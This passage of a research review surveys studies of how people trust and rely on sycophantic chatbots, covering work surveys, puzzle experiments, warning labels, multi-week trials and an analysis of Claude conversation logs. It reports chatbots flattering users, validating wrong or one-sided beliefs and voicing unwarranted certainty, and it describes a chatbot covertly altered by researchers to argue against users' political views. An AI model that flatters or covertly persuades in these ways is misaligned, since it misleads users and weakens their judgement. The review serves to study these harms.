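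People's expectations matter too, since most participants deferred to the AI before it had a track record. But expectations don't fully explain the deference, because the students who saw hints knew they came from an AI and mostly ignored them, although the instructions called the AI "experimental", which may have made them trust it less. High initial trust may also be partly justified, if people have learned from experience that chatbots answer many such questions correctly.

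Agreement can make people rely on their own mistakes. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly on human advisers, in which people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. A sycophantic chatbot would gain trust in the same way even when the user is wrong, and could then, as Batista and Griffiths put it, "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". A good adviser can also lose trust by disagreeing. One student in *Invisible Saboteurs* rejected the less sycophantic chatbot's correct diagnosis, then rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

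Obvious agreement put off Carro's participants, but most of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* did not notice the agreement and kept following bad advice. Of these experiments, only Carro's varied both agreement and ground-truth feedback, with about 25 people in each group. It is therefore still unclear how well feedback would protect people from less obvious flattery.

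## Critical thinking, checking and the effect of warnings

People rarely find out afterwards whether a chatbot's advice was right, but they can question an answer or look it up before they act on it. If agreeable chatbots lead people to do this less often, people will act on more mistakes, even if they say they trust the chatbot no more than before. But people also skip checking because it takes time, and saving time is often why they use a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to show both that people think less when they use AI and that agreeableness is part of the reason.

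### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks, giving 936 usable examples, including a nurse's leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and a teacher's picture about hand washing. The researchers explained critical thinking with examples, such as checking the accuracy of code, and then asked whether people had thought critically during each task. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could judge the AI's output.

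The workers reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher, and each point of confidence in judging the output with odds about 36% higher. On these estimates, a worker who thought critically on 60% of tasks when moderately confident in the AI would do so on about 43% when one point more confident.

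The workers mostly cited convenience or ability as reasons for not thinking critically. Of the 319 workers, 83 said they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative with a daily quota said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result." Another 58 found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

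None of the obstacles Lee and colleagues list concerns praise or agreement. This is only weak evidence that praise and agreement don't matter, because the survey had no questions about the AI's manner and people may not notice it. Most of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* did not.

Thinking less about an answer can also be sensible. One worker who asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional saw no need for critical thought, because it had always handled such tasks easily. The survey did not measure the quality of the AI's output, so its results cannot show which people had good reason to trust the AI and which were complacent. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have confused less effort in general with less critical thinking.

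### Students who find their chatbot flattering

Choudhary, Dastgeer and colleagues (2026) did ask about the AI's manner in *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a survey of 542 students at ten universities in Saudi Arabia who used AI for coursework. The students rated statements such as "The AI compliments my ideas regardless of their actual quality." They also rated how much the AI made them think, how much they left planning and checking to it (which the researchers call metacognitive laziness), how much they depended on it and how well they directed their own studies.

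Students who found their chatbot more sycophantic reported more laziness, more dependence and less autonomy. Those who said the chatbot made them think reported less laziness and more autonomy. How often students used AI was only weakly associated with autonomy.

The researchers fitted a statistical model in which sycophancy leads to laziness, laziness to dependence, and dependence to a loss of autonomy. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived sycophancy goes with 0.38 standard deviations more laziness. The same rise in laziness goes with 0.45 more dependence, and the same rise in dependence with 0.30 less autonomy. Multiplying the steps gives the strength of the whole chain:

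0.38 × 0.45 × (−0.30) ≈ −0.05

That is small. Adding the model's other routes from sycophancy to autonomy brings the total to −0.35.

But the researchers chose the direction of each step. Every student answered all the questions in one sitting, and the correlation between two answers is the same whichever one influences the other. A student who already depends on a chatbot may keep asking it for reassurance and so receive more flattery. Or anxiety may lead a student both to seek praise and to avoid difficult work, without either habit causing the other. A passing mood can also create a correlation, since a student who is fed up with AI that week may rate it poorly on every question.

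Choudhary and colleagues also tested the chain with part of it reversed, so that dependence came before laziness. The reversed chain was also statistically significant, though about half as strong, and they conclude that they can't determine the order from their data. Randomly assigning students to use a flattering chatbot or not would avoid this difficulty, because their anxiety or existing dependence couldn't influence who gets one.

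The study also measured overconfidence without relying on students' descriptions of themselves. Students predicted their score on a ten-question quiz, then took it without AI. How much they overestimated their score was almost unrelated to how sycophantic they thought their chatbot was, with a correlation of no more than 0.06 in either direction. This does not support the idea that flattery makes students overconfident, although students who notice flattery may be the ones it affects least.

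### Adopting a chatbot's wrong answers

Experiments can show what people do with AI advice, regardless of how they describe their habits. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over one step while still directing the reasoning, as people do when they use a calculator.

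Three preregistered experiments tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but the correct answer is five. Each participant tried seven such puzzles. Most had an assistant running on GPT-4o beside the puzzles and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation.

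The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. The columns for right and wrong assistants include puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, bonus and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

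In the first experiment, people with an assistant consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80%. They were also more confident in their answers overall than people without an assistant (77 versus 65 out of 100), although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers increased.

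The 80% figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was the one most likely to occur to people anyway. People without an assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. The faulty assistant often endorsed a person's first guess, much as a sycophantic chatbot would. But the researchers did not record first guesses, so they can't separate people who gave up a right answer because of the assistant from people whose mistake it confirmed.

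The rates also don't measure how much people thought. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as following the advice, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be reasonable when it is usually right, although the AI was not usually right here.

If people defer mainly for convenience, they should defer more when rushed. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the limit consulted the assistant on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without it, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% compared with 75%). But typing a question also takes time, so a 30-second limit is a poor test of ordinary convenience, where a chatbot may save hours of reading.

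In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback helps people resist a bad adviser. But people with a bonus and feedback also did much better without the assistant, and its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. These differences are imprecise because each person had only one puzzle without the assistant. The researchers also introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so either one could explain the improvement.

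People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average as for someone with average trust. However, people rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the assistant may have raised it.

Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people readily adopt an assistant's wrong answers even without flattery. The experiments did not vary how agreeable the assistant was, so they leave open whether flattery would increase this effect. The closest evidence comes from Yazan and colleagues' quiz, in which people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, even though they could look things up.

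### Checking without distrust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent users routinely check a chatbot's answers, whether or not they trust it. One participant described a chatbot as a "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it." If Pyae is right, agreeable AI could raise these users' trust without making them check less.

The argument is based on a survey of 153 people from technology-oriented online communities. Two-thirds agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and just over a third agreed that they generally trusted chatbots' answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17. If trust strongly discouraged checking, the correlation would have been clearly negative.

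The result depends heavily on five participants who gave the same rating to all ten questions, which suggests that they were not reading them. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout appears both trusting and careful, and someone who ticks "strongly disagree" appears neither, so a few such people can hide a negative relationship. Without these five participants, the correlation was −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats this as confirming the original result because it is still not statistically significant, but it is also compatible with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less.

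Measuring each attitude with a single question adds to the problem, because random variation in people's answers makes correlations look weaker. If 60% of the variation in each rating reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12.

Lee and colleagues' survey helps to explain Pyae's finding. It also found no detectable association between general trust in AI and critical thinking once it accounted for confidence in the particular task. A person may trust ChatGPT moderately in general, but check its figures and send its emails unread. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verified factual content and 52% numbers, but only 37% creative ideas. Pyae's evidence therefore shows only that general trust is a poor guide to whether frequent users think of themselves as checkers. It doesn't show that people check just as much when they are confident in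 a particular answer, the kind of confidence that agreement is most likely to raise.

The participants were also unusual, since 70 per cent were students and nearly half were in computing or IT. Their answers may describe habits they wish they had. Chat logs would show their behaviour more accurately, although they would miss any checking people do outside the chat.

Some answers are also harder to check than others. A student can look up a date, but to check who was right, the woman who quarrelled with her flatmate would have to ask the flatmate or a friend who knows them both. The chatbot's support may make her feel that she does not need to.

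### Labels that warn of flattery

Legislators are interested in warning users directly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals focus on telling people that they are talking to an AI, on the assumption that labels help people resist its influence.

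They tested that assumption in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. It repeated Cheng and colleagues' live chats about people's own conflicts, but gave every participant the affirming chatbot. Only a banner above the conversation differed:

- One group saw no banner.
- Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A third read that the chatbot was AI and might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong.
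- The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows how the two sycophancy warnings changed people's ratings, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Rating | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
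|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Conviction of being right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. The warnings would have seemed modestly successful if the researchers had measured only trust.

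The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The change in conviction (−0.08) is close to the change in trust (−0.11), and the margins of error overlap. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest improvement worth detecting. For the two sycophancy warnings, the margins of error on conviction include improvements as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small but worthwhile benefit.

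Any such benefit would still be small compared with the original problem. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the affirming chatbot raised trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and conviction by roughly 0.6, relative to a critical one. By that measure, the warnings removed between a third and three-fifths of the extra trust but only about a seventh of the extra conviction. Even an improvement of 0.20 would have removed only a third of the extra conviction. This comparison is rough because the warning experiment had no critical chatbot.

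### Why trust and influence can come apart

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood. In their experiment, people who saw the warnings felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who did not. They also cite earlier work on flattery between people, which found that compliments can influence people who recognise them as insincere.

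People may also believe a warning without applying it to themselves. The woman in the kitchen quarrel can accept that chatbots often side with people who are wrong and still think she was right this time. Psychologists have found a similar pattern with other kinds of influence, which people tend to think affect others more than themselves.

A simpler explanation is that a warning doesn't supply the other person's point of view, which the affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study seldom mentioned. A banner may make the woman doubt the chatbot's fairness, but it gives her no new reason to think she was wrong, because it doesn't explain why the kitchen was dirty or how her flatmate felt about being shouted at.

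The experiment did not test these explanations against one another. All of them imply that a trust questionnaire can miss much of a chatbot's influence, as one did when Cheng and colleagues told people that an AI had written the advice.

The experiment also does not show whether a warning makes people better judges of AI. Every participant used a sycophantic chatbot, so less trust was an improvement. If a warning lowered trust in an honest chatbot by the same amount, people would be no better at telling the two apart and might ignore good advice.

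### Longer warnings and lessons about AI

People can easily ignore a banner and may need a fuller explanation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 500 American adults, focusing on the use of AI for health information. The comparison group saw only the disclaimer quoted in the title. The other groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some people's cards covered AI in general and others' covered AI in health. Half of each group also learned how language models produce such errors.

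Everyone then read the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information. People who had seen the cards averaged 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is more than twice the effect of the banners on trust, although the two studies used different questions and settings. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise may have lowered it slightly further, but the evidence was borderline.

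The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In exploratory analyses, seeing the cards was associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among people who disliked effortful thinking. The researchers measured confidence rather than decisions, so they could not tell whether anyone became better at choosing when to rely on AI.

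The effect also depended on what people wanted from the AI. The cards reduced people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no detectable difference for emotional companionship, the only one of the five uses for which every group preferred AI. Warnings may therefore work least well where people most want an agreeable chatbot, perhaps because people looking for company worry less about factual errors.

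Ibrahim and colleagues cite two other studies with similarly discouraging results. In Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

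Lessons could even do harm if they make people think they understand AI better than they do. That would fit Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, where self-described experts followed the assistant more, although that result is only correlational. Reasoning ability showed a clearer advantage in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. However, a brief lesson is unlikely to give people that ability.

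Ibrahim and colleagues think developers should change chatbots as well as warn people about them. They suggest answers that include several points of view, or a chatbot that asks questions before it takes a side. Their experiment did not test either idea. In the kitchen quarrel, the chatbot might have asked the woman how her flatmate would describe it.

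## What happens over weeks of use

Trust measured after ten minutes with a chatbot may not last. Someone who uses an agreeable chatbot for a month may trust it more each week as she gets used to its support. Its compliments may instead lose their appeal, which psychologists call habituation. Or she may follow its advice, see some of it go wrong and trust it less.

A single-session experiment can't show which of these happens. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people use an AI. It cites work by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, in which people's trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. But experience corrects trust only if people find out about the errors, as Jones and colleagues showed in their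 experiments with feedback.

### Three weeks of agreement

The main evidence on repeated agreement comes from five preregistered studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. The first three were short. In one, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or a chatbot. They rated emotional care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) as much more important from someone close, but practical information as about equally important from both.

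The second study compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one among 391 people. The affirming chatbot provided what people had said they wanted from friends. Users rated it higher for emotional support, for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for giving them confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39).

In the third, 592 people talked to one of these chatbots, then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Users of the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

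The fourth study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, all running on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers built the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm. A second step removed any remaining approval from the neutral chatbot's replies.

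The table compares users of the sycophantic chatbot with users of the neutral one.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the AI, relative to other people | +0.25 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
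| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral chatbot. However, this difference appeared early and then persisted, so it is not evidence that a preference for the AI built up. The researchers also had no matching measure from before the trial, because the first survey asked about chatbots in general, not the one each person would use.

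Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. This comparison can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The result is also more tentative because the researchers listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome.

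Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only how understood they felt rose over the three weeks. It rose with both chatbots, but it started higher and climbed faster with the sycophantic one than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people wanted to seek advice, while certainty did not explain the effect. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, so people who liked the chatbot for some other reason may have given it higher ratings on both questions.

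Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only people's inclination to ask the AI differed clearly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not become less humble, feel less understood by others or rate themselves significantly further above average. They felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. With 1,364 people divided among four groups, the trial could have missed effects of around 0.1, but it would probably have detected effects as large as those in some single-session experiments.

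### Why the results differ from those of single sessions

After a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, and rated themselves further above average in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. These results probably differ from those of the three-week trial partly because of what the agreeable chatbot was compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that condemned the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found that its users were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. In a separate single-session study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This fits the suspicion that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues'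 experiments came from the critical chatbot's disagreement.

The timing and topics may matter too. Rathje and colleagues asked people to rate themselves soon after the chatbot had validated them, whereas the three-week trial compared self-ratings from before and after the trial. A brief boost could have faded between conversations. People in the trial could also change the subject each time, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it was unlikely to reinforce the same belief for weeks. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, kept returning to one question.

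One result does suggest a risk of overreliance. Throughout the trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot found its conversations more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other two chatbots. That advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user. The topics had no agreed right answers, so the trial could not show that people intended to follow bad advice more often.

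### Which chatbot people choose

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had three turns of conversation with each of the three chatbot styles, which were labelled only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to prefer a sycophantic chatbot without thinking its judgement is better, which is different from overtrusting it.

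In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, extra sycophancy slightly reduced demand for a chatbot. That study compared the more sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary model that was already agreeable, while participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose between a sycophantic chatbot and two designed not to affirm them. Those participants also chose based on first impressions, and a friendly chatbot can lose some of its appeal with use.

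### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of appeal in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They gave 1,996 British adults a chatbot to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

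A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers varied this behavior by adjusting the internal activity of a Llama model, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise and agreement. They created five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. The adjustment also affected agreement. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the friendliest, although both settings were more extreme than any used in the trial. The trial's results therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

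In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions fell while ratings of the colder ones rose at about the same rate. Developers who train models on ratings of short first conversations will overestimate how much people will like a friendly manner a month later.

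Attachment did not fade in the same way. At the end of each week, people rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, and sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, mainly in the final week when people were about to lose the chatbot, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment and were also the most appealing, while the friendliest put some people off. This matches the one-session experiments in which making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic brought little or no gain.

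Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency by grouping people according to whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at stopping had risen or fallen. In total, 23% liked it less but felt sadder about stopping. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users. This is a loose test of dependency, because even a slight change in each direction counted. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

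The trial did not measure trust directly, but some of its questions measured something close to it. Reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice, was 2.7 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also scored 14 points higher on seeming like a friend rather than a tool, a difference that had formed by the end of the first week. But people did not find them more helpful, and helpfulness ratings for both kinds of chatbot stayed steady. Friendliness seems to have changed how people saw their relationship with the chatbot without making it seem more competent.

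The clearest growth in reliance depended on the topic. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher. This may partly reflect the questions, since a conversation about sleep or a relationship offers more advice to act on than a debate about policy.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one session and most answered another survey about a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on whether these people intended to seek AI companionship, but raised that intention by nearly 6 points among people who used them regularly for four weeks. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, but the contrast suggests that some effects appear only with repeated use.

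The two trials had different results on whether people feel better understood over time. This feeling grew in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and faster with the friendlier versions. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot supported people's side in personal dilemmas, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy with an AI that argued for a set position. Support for one's own views may stay appealing longer than a friendly personality does, but no trial has compared the two directly.

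### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI also report a four-week trial, with a different way of making the chatbot engaging. They analysed data from 981 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

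People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but Fang and colleagues measured that trust only at the end, so either could have led to the other. The trial is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers varied the chatbot's voice and the subject of conversation but did not control how much it agreed with users.

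### Does familiarity raise trust?

Trust in a chatbot may grow with use even if nobody makes it more agreeable. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and varied whether it tailored its advice to the user. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than tailoring did.

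*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured trust itself in a longer experiment. The researchers built their own chatbot and paid American voters to complete tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first four weeks. The increase may have been earned, if people found the chatbot useful, or it may have come from familiarity alone.

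The researchers then secretly changed the chatbot for some of the 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, it argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. These participants rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much.

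This resembles the test for earned trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Trust did not appear to respond when the chatbot became less impartial, but the people with the altered chatbot had little evidence of the change. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of these people never saw it mentioned.

### Accuracy, dropout and assigned use

None of these trials tested whether people's trust followed the AI's accuracy over time. Ibrahim and colleagues asked whom people would turn to, Kirk and colleagues asked about attachment and helpfulness, and Velez and colleagues tracked trust but not how often the chatbot was right. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions from an AI, but only after the last session, so the test couldn't show whether overreliance had grown. Kirk and colleagues also collected data on whether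 the AI swayed moral judgements and donations to charity, but they are saving that data for a separate paper.

Dropout can make trust appear to grow. Suppose 80 people rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.6. If the 20 doubters leave, the average rises to 4.0 although nobody has changed their mind. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of chatbot users did not complete every session, and about 9% of those who began Kirk and colleagues' trial did not reach the end. Neither team found that the kind of chatbot significantly affected who left, so dropout probably did not distort their comparisons between chatbots much. The MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people and finished with 981, partly because the researchers excluded people who missed too many sessions, so its results describe unusually diligent users.

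The researchers also paid people to keep talking. Someone who finds a flattering chatbot irritating would normally stop using it, while someone who enjoys it might talk to it for hours. Assigned use hides both reactions. It can also exaggerate a chatbot's influence by ensuring that people have a particular conversation. Velez and colleagues assigned some participants a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view of universal basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert arguments in conversations that people steered themselves moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations.

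## What records of real conversations show

Records of ordinary use avoid the problems of paying people to have assigned conversations, and they cover far more people. But they contain only what the user and the chatbot wrote, so they seldom show whether the user's story was true, how much the user believed the reply, or what the user did afterward.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

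In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from the models' ratings and from summaries of groups of similar chats.

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm, since a conversation could distort users' beliefs about the world, their moral judgements, or their actions. For each kind, they distinguished the potential for harm from signs that it had happened. The potential to distort beliefs was mild if Claude let a small factual error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. For judgements and actions, the rating depended on how much the user handed over to Claude. The researchers used the models to look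 for actual harm only in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

| What the chat could distort | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Sign of actual distortion | Share with actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | The user adopts the belief or acts on it | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | The user regrets a judgement taken from Claude | None found |
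| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | The user sends a message Claude wrote and regrets it | 0.018% |

Some of the actual distortion of beliefs may have occurred in conversations with only moderate potential for it, so the two figures for beliefs do not mean that severe potential led to actual distortion in about two-thirds of cases.

Sycophancy was the most common way these conversations could distort beliefs. Claude more often validated what the user already thought than invented something false. It also expressed certainty about things it could not know, most often what another person was thinking or feeling, as a chatbot would if it explained a flatmate's motives after hearing one side of a quarrel. Users usually asked for validation and built on it, and rarely tested their beliefs against other evidence.

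The risk was highest in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Roughly 40% of all conversations were about software, so the overall average understates the risk for someone asking about a partner or a friend.

Small classification errors can greatly distort estimates of something this rare. If 500 in a million conversations contained distorted beliefs, a classifier that found them all but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others would report about 1,000 cases, twice the true number. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of the human ones. This supports the general pattern but not the exact rates, because a one-level error can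 turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers present their results as a broad picture.

Other errors make the count too low. Someone who never realises that Claude misled them will not complain, and someone who does realise may not go back to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably minimums.

Even very low rates can affect many people. If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers calculate that about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The same arithmetic gives 48,000 conversations that actually distort them. But other chatbots have different models and users, so their rates could be much higher or lower. The logs also don't show how many of these people would have reached the same false belief without a chatbot.

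The closest thing to trust that the study measured was "authority projection", in which users place Claude's judgement above their own. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority or was emotionally attached to it. Excessive trust would produce this pattern, but so would a personal crisis that made someone both more deferential and more easily misled.

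### Rising rates and high approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for trends in a sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

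The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The newer models may have contributed, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out. Personal topics also became more common, but that explains only part of the rise, because the rate increased within those topics too.

The users may have changed as well. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, if better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will leave a thumbs-down about faulty code. Emotional conversations will then make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if they have not become more common overall. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much each factor contributed.

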